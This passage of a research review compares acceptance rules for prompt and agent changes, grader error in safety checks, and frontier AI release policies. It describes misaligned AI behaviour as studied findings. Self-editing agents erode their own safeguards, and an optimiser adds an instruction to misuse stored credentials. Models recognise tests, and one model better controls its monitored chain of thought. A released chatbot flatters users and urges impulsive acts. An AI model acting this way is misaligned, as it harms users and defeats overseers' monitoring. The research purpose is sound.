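- A calibrated gate shrinks the measured gain, using a pilot run that showed how good or bad rewrites usually are. It accepts a rewrite only if the shrunken estimate and the measured gain are both positive.
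- Select-then-confirm chooses the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.

Select-then-confirm is closest to the strict rule in the company's case. The table shows the real gain after complete runs with 16 selection questions.

| Task and model | Greedy | Select-then-confirm | Calibrated gate | Significance test |
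|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 0.0 |

Across all 32 pairs of runs, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the difference was not significant. On TREC with the 7B model, however, select-then-confirm did significantly worse, ending below greedy acceptance in all eight pairs. The calibrated gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance overall, which was also not a significant difference.

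Select-then-confirm did not fix the exaggerated scores either. At the end of the runs, the loops' own scores were still 10 to 18 points too high on average. The loop used the same confirmation half in every round, so that half was no longer untouched after the first decision. It was also small, because the 16 questions were split into halves of eight. A team that makes one decision on 300 unread prompts is in a much better position than these runs, which tested only a small, reused confirmation set.

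Agreement between two halves is a fairly weak test. *Masked Erosion* (2026) analyzes the case where a new version is identical to the old one, so random variation alone decides which scores higher. Greedy acceptance takes the new version just under half the time. A rule that requires neither half to get worse and at least one to improve still takes it up to a third of the time.

### Why better decisions did not add up

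The stricter rules made better individual decisions. Hu and Tang replayed single choices from earlier runs and drew fresh questions for each. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision raised it by 0.28 points under the calibrated gate and by 0.06 under select-then-confirm.

The calibrated gate's gains came mostly from accepting fewer rewrites. It accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, and more than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful. When most proposed rewrites are bad, rejecting nearly all of them is a good policy for any single decision.

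Over a whole run, however, refusing changes can mean missing improvements. On TREC, most rewrites of the one-sentence starting instruction were improvements, and later rounds built on them. Only two changes passed the significance test in eight runs with the smaller model, so most of those runs kept the starting instruction throughout. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, accepting nothing was close to the best policy.

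Greedy acceptance may also become unintentionally stricter. Suppose an instruction is accepted after getting 14 of 16 questions right, partly by luck, when its true accuracy would predict 11. The next rewrite has to beat 14 on the same questions. Without similar luck, it will lose even if it is slightly better. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It would explain why greedy loops with 16 questions accepted only about two changes in 20 rounds.

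An exploratory experiment fits this explanation. A greedy loop that drew new questions in every round accepted twice as many changes as one that kept the same questions, but it gained 14.4 points compared with 21.3. The experiment covered one task with three runs per version, and Hu and Tang don't claim to have isolated the cause. If they are right, reusing a test set makes the reported score less reliable but protects the system from some bad changes, and a stricter rule further restricts a loop that already accepts fewer changes.

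### PACE: accepting a change by betting

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about strict acceptance. PACE tests the current prompt and a proposed one on the same questions and counts only those that exactly one of them gets right. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the stake on the proposed prompt at each counted question. This multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the proposed prompt got the question right and by 0.5 if the current prompt did. PACE accepts the proposed prompt once the stake reaches 20.

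If the new prompt is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough without raising its error rate. The new prompt needs at least eight more wins than losses, so PACE can easily miss a small gain. The guarantee covers each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless prompts could accept five of them on average.

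ZayxShawn tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate language model proposed one edit per round, and the acceptance rule reused the same 40 questions. An audit on 120 other questions measured the real effect. In the "planted" experiments, the starting prompt contained a harmful line that the proposer could remove. In the "sampled" experiments, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. "False" is the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement in the audit.

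| Experiment and model | Greedy: accepted per run | Greedy: false | Greedy: change in accuracy (points) | PACE: accepted per run | PACE: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Planted, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| Sampled, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sampled, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Sampled, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

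In every run of the planted experiments, PACE accepted only the one real improvement. That improvement was very large, and an ordinary paired test on a fixed number of questions detected it just as reliably. With a milder harmful line, greedy acceptance recovered 18 points and PACE recovered 14. The 20-point advantage on the 3B model is within the variation between the five runs.

The high false rates also call for caution because the audit counts neutral edits as false. It can't reliably classify small changes either, since one answer out of 120 is worth 0.8 points. The audit does show that greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt when there was little to gain. It is less certain that this does harm, since average accuracy fell by only a few points in the two smaller models and not at all in the largest.

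Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, where greedy loops on Banking77 with 16 questions lost 5.4 points. In the preregistered runs, the loops lost 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the decline did not replicate. Harmful changes were still common. Across the four settings with 16 questions, 19 of the 69 changes that greedy acceptance kept lowered held-out accuracy, similar to the rate ZayxShawn found in the planted experiments.

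The preregistered runs did not include PACE. Hu and Tang tested the published version only on single decisions. With 16 questions, it avoided the losses of greedy acceptance by accepting almost nothing. With 128 questions, its average decision was worth 0.43 points, about the same as the 0.50 for greedy acceptance. Their results are therefore evidence against the claim that greedy acceptance usually degrades a system, but they do not show how PACE would perform over a whole run with enough questions.

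Luck probably also affects the two loops differently. Hu and Tang's loop scored each instruction once and kept the score, so an instruction that scored well by luck was hard to replace. In the sampled experiments, greedy acceptance changed the prompt up to 21 times on 40 questions, which would be hard to explain if a lucky score had stayed in place. If the loop rescored the current prompt in each round, a lucky score did not last, and the next edit had a new chance to win by luck.

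### Choosing under a limit on harm

These loops try to raise accuracy, whereas a safety veto has to keep a harm within a limit. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) tested rules for doing this. In its example, a ride-hailing company pays drivers extra to work in certain zones. The payments draw drivers away from neighbouring zones, so the plan with the most trips overall may worsen service where passengers already wait longest. The company therefore limits how many trips the 46 worst-served zones may lose.

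Kim and colleagues took demand and waiting times from 3.1 million real trips in New York and simulated the effects of the payments. They therefore knew the true harm of every plan and could count false passes exactly, which is almost never possible with a real system. They used one half of the simulated data to generate 8 to 16 candidate plans and the other half to test them. The rules also allowed for keeping the existing system.

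The table covers six months of data in the scenario where only the worst-served zones suffer. The target was for at most 5% of selections to break the limit. Extra trips count as zero when a rule keeps the existing system.

| Rule | Selections that broke the limit | Kept the existing system | Extra trips per half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan whose estimated harm is within the limit | 755 of 4,722 (16%) | 2% | 307 |
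| Safety bounds on all plans at once | 2 of 3,571 (0.06%) | 26% | 176 |
| Fixed sequence of tests | 4 of 3,648 (0.1%) | 24% | 167 |
| Seldonian test of one plan | 0 of 2,840 | 41% | 169 |
| Best safe plan, with perfect knowledge | 0 of 4,762 | 1% | 325 |

A rule that applied a fixed safety margin to estimates from the first half of the data did even worse than the plain estimates and broke the limit in about half of its selections. All the safety tests easily met the target, but they produced over 40% fewer extra trips than the simplest rule.

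The single Seldonian test kept the existing system much more often than bounding all plans did, but its average benefit was almost the same. In a second scenario, where the payments could harm every zone, it did slightly better. In this simulation, the company would have lost very little by allowing only one candidate and no fallback.

Caution prevented fewer changes as data accumulated. The method that places bounds on all plans kept the existing system 76% of the time with one month of data and 4% with two years.

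How much a safety test helps depends on the candidates. In the scenario where every zone could suffer, harmful plans also tended to reduce total trips, so picking the plan with the highest estimated benefit avoided most of them. The simplest rule broke the limit in under 1% of selections there. When Kim and colleagues used a better method to generate plans, the share of unsafe candidates fell from 34% to between 1% and 2%, and the simplest rule also met the target in the scenario with the worst-served zones. Steering a chatbot looks more like the difficult case, since its benefit and harm tend to rise together.

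The tests also relied on a correct model of how zones affect each other. When trips linked distant zones and the model ignored this, more than half of the selected plans broke the limit even with the safety bounds.

### Where the results conflict

All four studies show the winner's curse, and using fresh data corrected the reported results whenever the researchers had not used those data to make the selection.

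Studies conflict on whether a strict rule leads to a better final system. *SAGE* (2026) reports the strongest result in favour. Its gate on edits to an agent's written skills guards against lucky scores and against edits that raise the average but break tasks. It gave the highest final score in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, in one case raising the score from 34.15 to 48.78, and reduced the rate of regressions in 19 of them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) likewise shows a greedy loop losing an early gain in later rounds.

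Hu and Tang found no such advantage, but they tested different rules on short instructions and simple questions. A check for newly broken tasks may help an agent with many skills, because an edit that fixes one kind of task can easily damage another. Nobody has run the same rules on both kinds of system. Until someone does, it is safer to expect a strict rule to prevent false claims than to raise the final score.

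Most of this evidence is about accuracy, but the stakes are different for a safety veto. An accuracy loop that accepts a bad edit loses a few points and may recover them later, while a company that releases a harmful chatbot may not be able to undo the damage. So a safety rule could be worth using even if it slightly lowers average performance. Kim and colleagues measure this tradeoff directly, but for simulated taxi trips.

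*Masked Erosion* comes closer to the company's problem, since it examines whether self-improving agents keep their safeguards. One of its acceptance rules takes any change that raises the score, unless an audit of a fifth of the harm cases finds harm that only the new version causes. But if an agent has two protections against the same harm and an edit removes one, the other still prevents the harm, so an audit of the agent's behaviour may find nothing wrong until a later edit removes the second.

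## When can a pass or a veto mislead?

A company can follow its selection rule exactly and still adopt a harmful chatbot or reject one that would have reduced harm. The safety check measures only the share of answers that one grader labels harmful, for one kind of prompt and one chatbot setup. That share may not reflect the harm the company wants to prevent.

### What grader error does to a 5% limit

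The company's plan names a grading model, which will miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how these errors change the measured rate:

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The pass mark stays at the company's 8 flagged answers in 300 throughout the table.

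| Grader | Measured rate at a true rate of 5% | Chance that a 5% candidate passes | Chance that a 2% candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 5.0% | 3.4% | 85% |
| Misses 20% of harmful answers | 4.0% | 15% | 95% |
| Misses 40% of harmful answers | 3.0% | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 20% and flags 2% of harmless answers | 5.9% | 0.7% | 26% |

A grader that misses a fifth of harmful answers raises the effective limit from 5% to 6.25%. Even a low false-alarm rate has a large effect, because nearly all the answers are harmless. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of them, the measured rate rises by almost two percentage points, and the company then rejects a good candidate about three times in four.

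Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small sample of answers. They estimate both error rates from the sample, adjust the limit, and add a margin for the uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers to calibrate the grader in the last row. Under Feng and colleagues' approximate formula, the company could allow 10 flagged answers if it knew the error rates exactly, but only 8 if it has to estimate them. Almost all of that reduction comes from uncertainty about false alarms, so labels on harmless answers are more useful here.

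The correction mainly helps with large tests, such as one with 10,000 machine-graded answers and 100 human labels. With 300 answers, the company could have people grade them all, although people also disagree about what counts as harmful.

A grader's error rates can also depend on whose answers it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores made the more accurate model look worse. The company should therefore calibrate its grader on answers from both the steered chatbot and the incumbent.

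A grader's accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. A grader that looks accurate overall could therefore miss much of the harm a particular candidate causes.

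### Graders that react to surface features

Steering against flattery deliberately changes a chatbot's tone. If the grader treats bluntness as a sign of harm, or politeness as a sign of safety, the candidate's score will change even if the substance of its answers does not.

In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested for this kind of error in guards, models that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run. In one of their datasets, attacks arrive in outside text that carries an "information" tag. The tag accompanied all 352 unsafe actions but also 321 of the 868 safe ones. A guard could therefore catch every unsafe action by blocking whenever the tag was present, without identifying any of the attacks.

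The researchers chose 64 actions with the tag, half of them safe, and edited how each one was presented. One edit renamed the tag "untrusted external content", another replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes, and a placebo changed only the spacing. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 because, of seven guards, its decisions had followed the tag most closely. It judged each version three times. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often it blocked an action.

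| Edit | All actions | Safe actions only |
|---|---|---|
| New tag | −8.3 | −16.7 |
| Coded tool names | +11.5 | +22.9 |
| Spacing only | −1.6 | −3.1 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe action in every version, so the edits changed only how often it raised false alarms. Its measured accuracy was 73% on the originals, 82% with the new tag and 62% with the coded names. A company using this guard could have passed or rejected the same agent depending on what the agent's tools were called.

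The same two edits changed GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking by 0.0 and 1.0 points, so the effect did not appear in every guard. Some of Haiku's sensitivity may be reasonable, since the new tag describes the source of the text more clearly and a coded name hides a clue about what the tool does.

Before it freezes its grader, the company could run a similar test by rewriting some labelled answers in a warmer or blunter tone, without changing their substance, and checking whether the grader's labels change. It should also grade the originals several times, because a grader can give different labels to identical text.

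Evaluators should also test the grader on kinds of request that weren't used to tune it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a crude rule that classified each action only by whether its tool had usually appeared in safe or unsafe actions. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.90 on familiar domains but 0.50 on a new one.

### When the chatbot runs differently in use

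Developers often test a model by sending it a prompt and reading the answer, but in use they may wrap it in a scaffold, software that calls the model several times or gives it tools. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, preregistered a study of whether safety scores survive this change. It compared direct answers from six models with their answers in three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools.
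- The critic scaffold has a second copy of the model review the answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether the model refuses the right requests. The table, based on 60,112 scored answers, shows the percentage of safe answers without a scaffold and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

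| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All six | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, ReAct and the critic stayed within 2 points of direct answers, which Gringras had registered as the margin for practical equivalence. Differences between individual models were much larger. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

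Part of the drop under map-reduce may come from the test format. Most questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options before passing on the parts. When Gringras asked matched questions in a separate experiment, models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time with options and 53.3% without them, though the two formats also used different scoring methods. It is therefore unclear how much the models' behaviour worsened under map-reduce. Whatever the cause, scores from direct answers predicted scores under map-reduce poorly.

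The study lists several departures from its registered plan. Gringras changed the main statistical model, added a sixth AI model, and replaced a set of "sycophancy" questions that turned out to test factual knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, had helped build the test software. Without its results, the average drop under map-reduce was 5.6 points, so the main finding does not depend on that model.

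The best remedy is to treat the scaffold as part of the candidate: the company should freeze the steering vector, system prompt, tools and surrounding software together, and run the check on the whole system. If the company later changes the scaffold, the earlier pass no longer covers the chatbot. The prompts used in the check must also resemble real requests, since a valid bound can fail on new kinds of input, as SafeRestore's did on new types of defect.

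Even in a realistic setup, a pass may mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that all 12 models they studied could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and then cause more harm in ordinary use.

It is uncertain how often models behave differently because they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety tests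 with how often it does so in ordinary use. A higher rate in the safety tests suggests that the prompts are unrealistic, but a model that never mentions a test may still recognise it.

### Safeguards that disappear one at a time

A check for harmful answers doesn't measure privacy leaks or bad medical advice. It can also miss a weakness in the chatbot's defenses against the harm it does measure. Suppose a separate filter blocks most harmful answers before they reach users. Steering could weaken the chatbot's own refusals without changing what users see, and the candidate would pass. The harm would appear only when the company replaced the filter.

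*Masked Erosion* measures how agents that edit their own instructions lose overlapping safeguards like these. In one experiment, an agent's notes sometimes contained another user's login details, and four written safeguards discouraged the agent from using them. With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two safeguards was enough on its own. The researchers define a system's margin as the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would push the rate of harm above 5%, and the original system had a margin of 2.

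In one experiment, loops proposed deleting one safeguard per round. A deletion caused new harm in 1.6% of test cases if the remaining safeguards were sufficient, compared with 42.2% if they were not. When the remaining safeguards are sufficient, more test data would not reveal the lost protection, because the system is still safe.

To expose the loss, the researchers gave the final instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. The table covers six loops for each acceptance rule.

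| Accept a deletion if the agent | Loops that lost protection | Average margin left | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Solves more tasks and passes a 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Solves more tasks and stays safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Solves significantly more tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

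The 120-run audit is the closest of these to the company's safety check. Every system remained safe with the original model, but five of the six ended with a margin of only 1.

The significance test did best here because the safeguards barely hindered the agent, so deleting them rarely brought a significant gain. In a second environment, where safeguards made the work harder, their removal often passed the same test. Testing on more tasks could make this worse, because smaller gains could then count as significant. At one setting for how much the safeguards hindered the work, loops that tested 20 tasks per round stayed protected in all six runs, while loops that tested 40 lost protection in all six.

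One proposed remedy is to put the safety instructions where the editing process cannot change them. The other is to repeat the harm test with each safeguard removed in turn. When safeguards reduced task success, the second remedy kept every loop protected but lowered success by 35 points. Freezing only the most important safeguard also kept every loop protected and lowered success by 5 points.

Freezing part of a prompt does not stop an optimisation loop from adding harmful text elsewhere. The prompt optimiser GEPA left every credential rule intact, but in two of three optimisation runs it added an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. With the weaker model, those two versions misused credentials in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 test runs, compared with none of 80 for the original.

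These experiments were designed to stress-test the acceptance rules, and most of the deletions were planted, so they don't measure how often real systems lose safeguards this way. A sensible precaution would be for the company to run the safety prompts with and without the filter, and to write down a limit for each beforehand.

### When small changes add up

The rate of harmful answers can rise past an acceptable level over many changes, even if every change passes. Suppose the company allowed each candidate a rate up to 1 percentage point above the incumbent's. Each new incumbent becomes the standard for the next candidate, so after ten adoptions the rate could be 10 points higher. A fixed 5% limit prevents this, as does comparing every candidate with the original chatbot.

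A fixed limit helps only if the measure can detect the harm. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) gives an example from a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing some sushi. Four proposed updates earned the same reward in the same number of steps, but two disturbed the sushi. No rule based only on reward and steps can separate the safe updates from the harmful ones, whatever threshold it uses.

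DoppelVet checks a proposed update to an agent's stored programs or memories by comparing it with an alternative that has the same scores but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting point, and a language model judges whether the proposed update is riskier. Because the order in which the updates appear can affect the model's answer, the model judges the pair in both orders and DoppelVet averages the two risk scores. If DoppelVet finds no suitable alternative, the agent stays unchanged. DoppelVet never adopts the alternative automatically.

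Duan and colleagues followed 464 programs in simulated worlds through ten rounds of updates. Under the existing acceptance rule, 30.4% became less safe at some point. With DoppelVet, only two programs (0.4%) did, and the method still kept 89.6% of the safe updates.

The benefit was smaller for customer-service agents, which broke a rule in 34 of 176 conversations instead of 40. Stronger judges also gained little in the simulated worlds. Claude Opus 5 ranked a harmful update as riskier than a safe one 99.4% of the time without the comparison and 99.6% with it.

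DoppelVet may be most useful when a team has a weak judge and can replay an agent's behaviour exactly. But it cannot certify that either update is safe, because if both are harmful, a comparison can only identify the less harmful one.

### When the incumbent is unsafe

Keeping the incumbent after a veto is safe only if the incumbent is still safe, which it may not be even if it passed the safety check last year.

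Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied language models that repeatedly edited programs to make them cheaper to run. The original programs checked permission before every protected action. Some edited versions saved money by storing and reusing the answer, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then added a new way to revoke permission, which the stored answer did not reflect. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed the earlier tests. The original programs still worked correctly.

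In a second experiment, old test scores kept unsafe programs in use in 22 of 48 histories, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When the researchers rescored the programs under the new rules, the system chose a correct one in every history. Three of the 48 were still unsafe on a separate set of tests, so rescoring helps only as far as the tests cover the new conditions.

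The third experiment kept the rules unchanged and is closest to a safety veto. Each case began with an unsafe incumbent and two proposed repairs. All three programs failed the tests in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and in 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety.

Zhang and colleagues recommend falling back to a version that passes the current tests, or pausing the system if no version does. In their main study, systems that followed this policy ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. But their experiments always began with a correct program, and a company may not have a safe earlier chatbot to return to.

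The company should therefore check its incumbent too and write down what it will do if both systems fail, such as restricting the chatbot to safer topics or switching it off. If it plans to test an older version after a veto, that test needs its own share of the error budget.

### The cost of vetoing a protective change

A veto can also block a change that would have reduced harm. Suppose the current chatbot gives harmful answers to 8% of dangerous requests, and a new intervention would lower this to 4%. The company's check would reject the new candidate 85% of the time, leaving in place a chatbot that gives harmful answers twice as often. An intervention that lowered the rate to 6% would almost never pass, although it would prevent a quarter of the harmful answers.

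A larger test would reduce false vetoes for the first intervention but would not help the second, whose true rate is above the limit. For an intervention meant to reduce harm, the company can instead test whether it does less harm than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent gives 24 harmful answers to the 300 prompts. The candidate fixes 15 of them and introduces 3 new ones, so it gives 12 harmful answers. The two systems differ on 18 prompts, and if they were equally harmful, a split at least this favourable to the candidate would occur only 0.4% of the time. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but the candidate still fails the 5% check.

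If the company would otherwise keep the incumbent running, it should adopt the safer candidate and keep looking for a better one. If it could switch the chatbot off until a candidate meets the 5% limit, the veto may still be right. The company has to choose between these policies before the check.

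## Do AI developers decide on releases in this way?

The largest AI developers do not use the strict rule for their main models. They test a model while they are still training it, fix the problems they find and test again. People inside the company then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developers' published practices do include parts of the rule, such as tests that can block a release and tests that use material kept out of training.

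### How OpenAI released a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released a chatbot with the fault that the company in the flattery example wants to remove. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

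The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The combination was a new candidate, and OpenAI did test it before launch:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that measured behaviour.
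- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly name sycophancy.
- No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Its safety tests could already block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

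A selection rule fixed in advance would not have caught the problem by itself. Without a written limit on sycophancy, the update would have passed, and a rule based only on scores would have excluded the testers' warning. The rule would have helped if OpenAI had written beforehand that an objection from expert testers stops a launch, however much users like the model. Such a veto is meant to stop a measured benefit from outweighing a vague concern about harm, as happened here.

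OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. This gives testers' impressions more weight but sets no threshold for how serious a concern must be to stop a launch.

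The process had become stricter by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes "new blocking alignment evaluations". These evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, came before wider use even inside the company. The card also reports simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, on which Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its account of these conversations gives no score that would have stopped the release.

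### Current practice on five points

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's standing safety framework for catastrophic risks. The table compares version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, with what OpenAI did for Astra.

| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the candidate fixed before the safety test? | Not for every test. Some outside evaluators had pre-release versions | The policy does not say |
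| Is the pass mark fixed beforehand? | Partly. Some capability tests have "indicative thresholds" | No. The policy describes dangerous capabilities but names no tests or scores that decide |
| Are the test data unused? | Some are | The policy does not say |
| Can a test block release? | Alignment tests can block internal use. Leaders decide on public release | Leaders decide, using all the evidence |
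| What follows a failure? | Delay, stronger safeguards and more tests | Delay in some situations, which depend on competitors |

Google DeepMind also organises its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), around dangerous capabilities. On its website, the company promises to look for these capabilities "throughout the model lifecycle", so testing starts before a candidate is finished. It involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new version an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

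### What the thresholds decide

The company in the flattery example rejects a candidate that exceeds its limit. OpenAI's framework instead requires stronger safeguards for a model that crosses a capability threshold, and OpenAI can still release the model if its leaders consider those safeguards sufficient. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity.

OpenAI used four tests to help decide whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as correct.

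| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as having High capability in this area. The result on the third test depended on how OpenAI counted refusals, but OpenAI had used the same method in earlier system cards. OpenAI does not say in the card how many thresholds a model must cross to count as High.

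OpenAI was less sure how to test for the Critical level in biology. It retired two of its three earlier tests and added three new ones, and it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set preliminary thresholds for the new tests. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four tests then in use. OpenAI had begun working on the new tests before it tested Astra, but it does not say in the card whether it set their thresholds before it saw Astra's scores.

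OpenAI relies more on judgement for the alignment tests. It monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This worked less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing its greater respect for safety restrictions. It said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not state the limit in that passage. Under a strict veto on monitoring, better results on other tests could not have made up for this decline.

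Anthropic relies on judgement more openly, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its experts instead write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it.

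Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which was already in use and which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It finds Opus 5 no more capable overall and reports no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save work, but they can let small increases in risk add up. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because it was less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It is not obvious how a fixed pass mark could take account of such disclosures.

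### How the commitments changed

Developers revise these policies often. The table gives the main changes that affect how tests lead to decisions.

| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced tests specified in advance with an argument that a model is far enough from a dangerous capability | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
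| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | The ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | The levels first considered would not need those safeguards |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | It would add unnecessary complexity |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped a promise not to release models above "medium risk" | Safety will depend increasingly on real-world safeguards |
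| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from safety standards it recommends for the whole industry | If one developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat better |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Steady or slowing AI progress does not cross the threshold for automated research, even if AI tools are speeding up the work | The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

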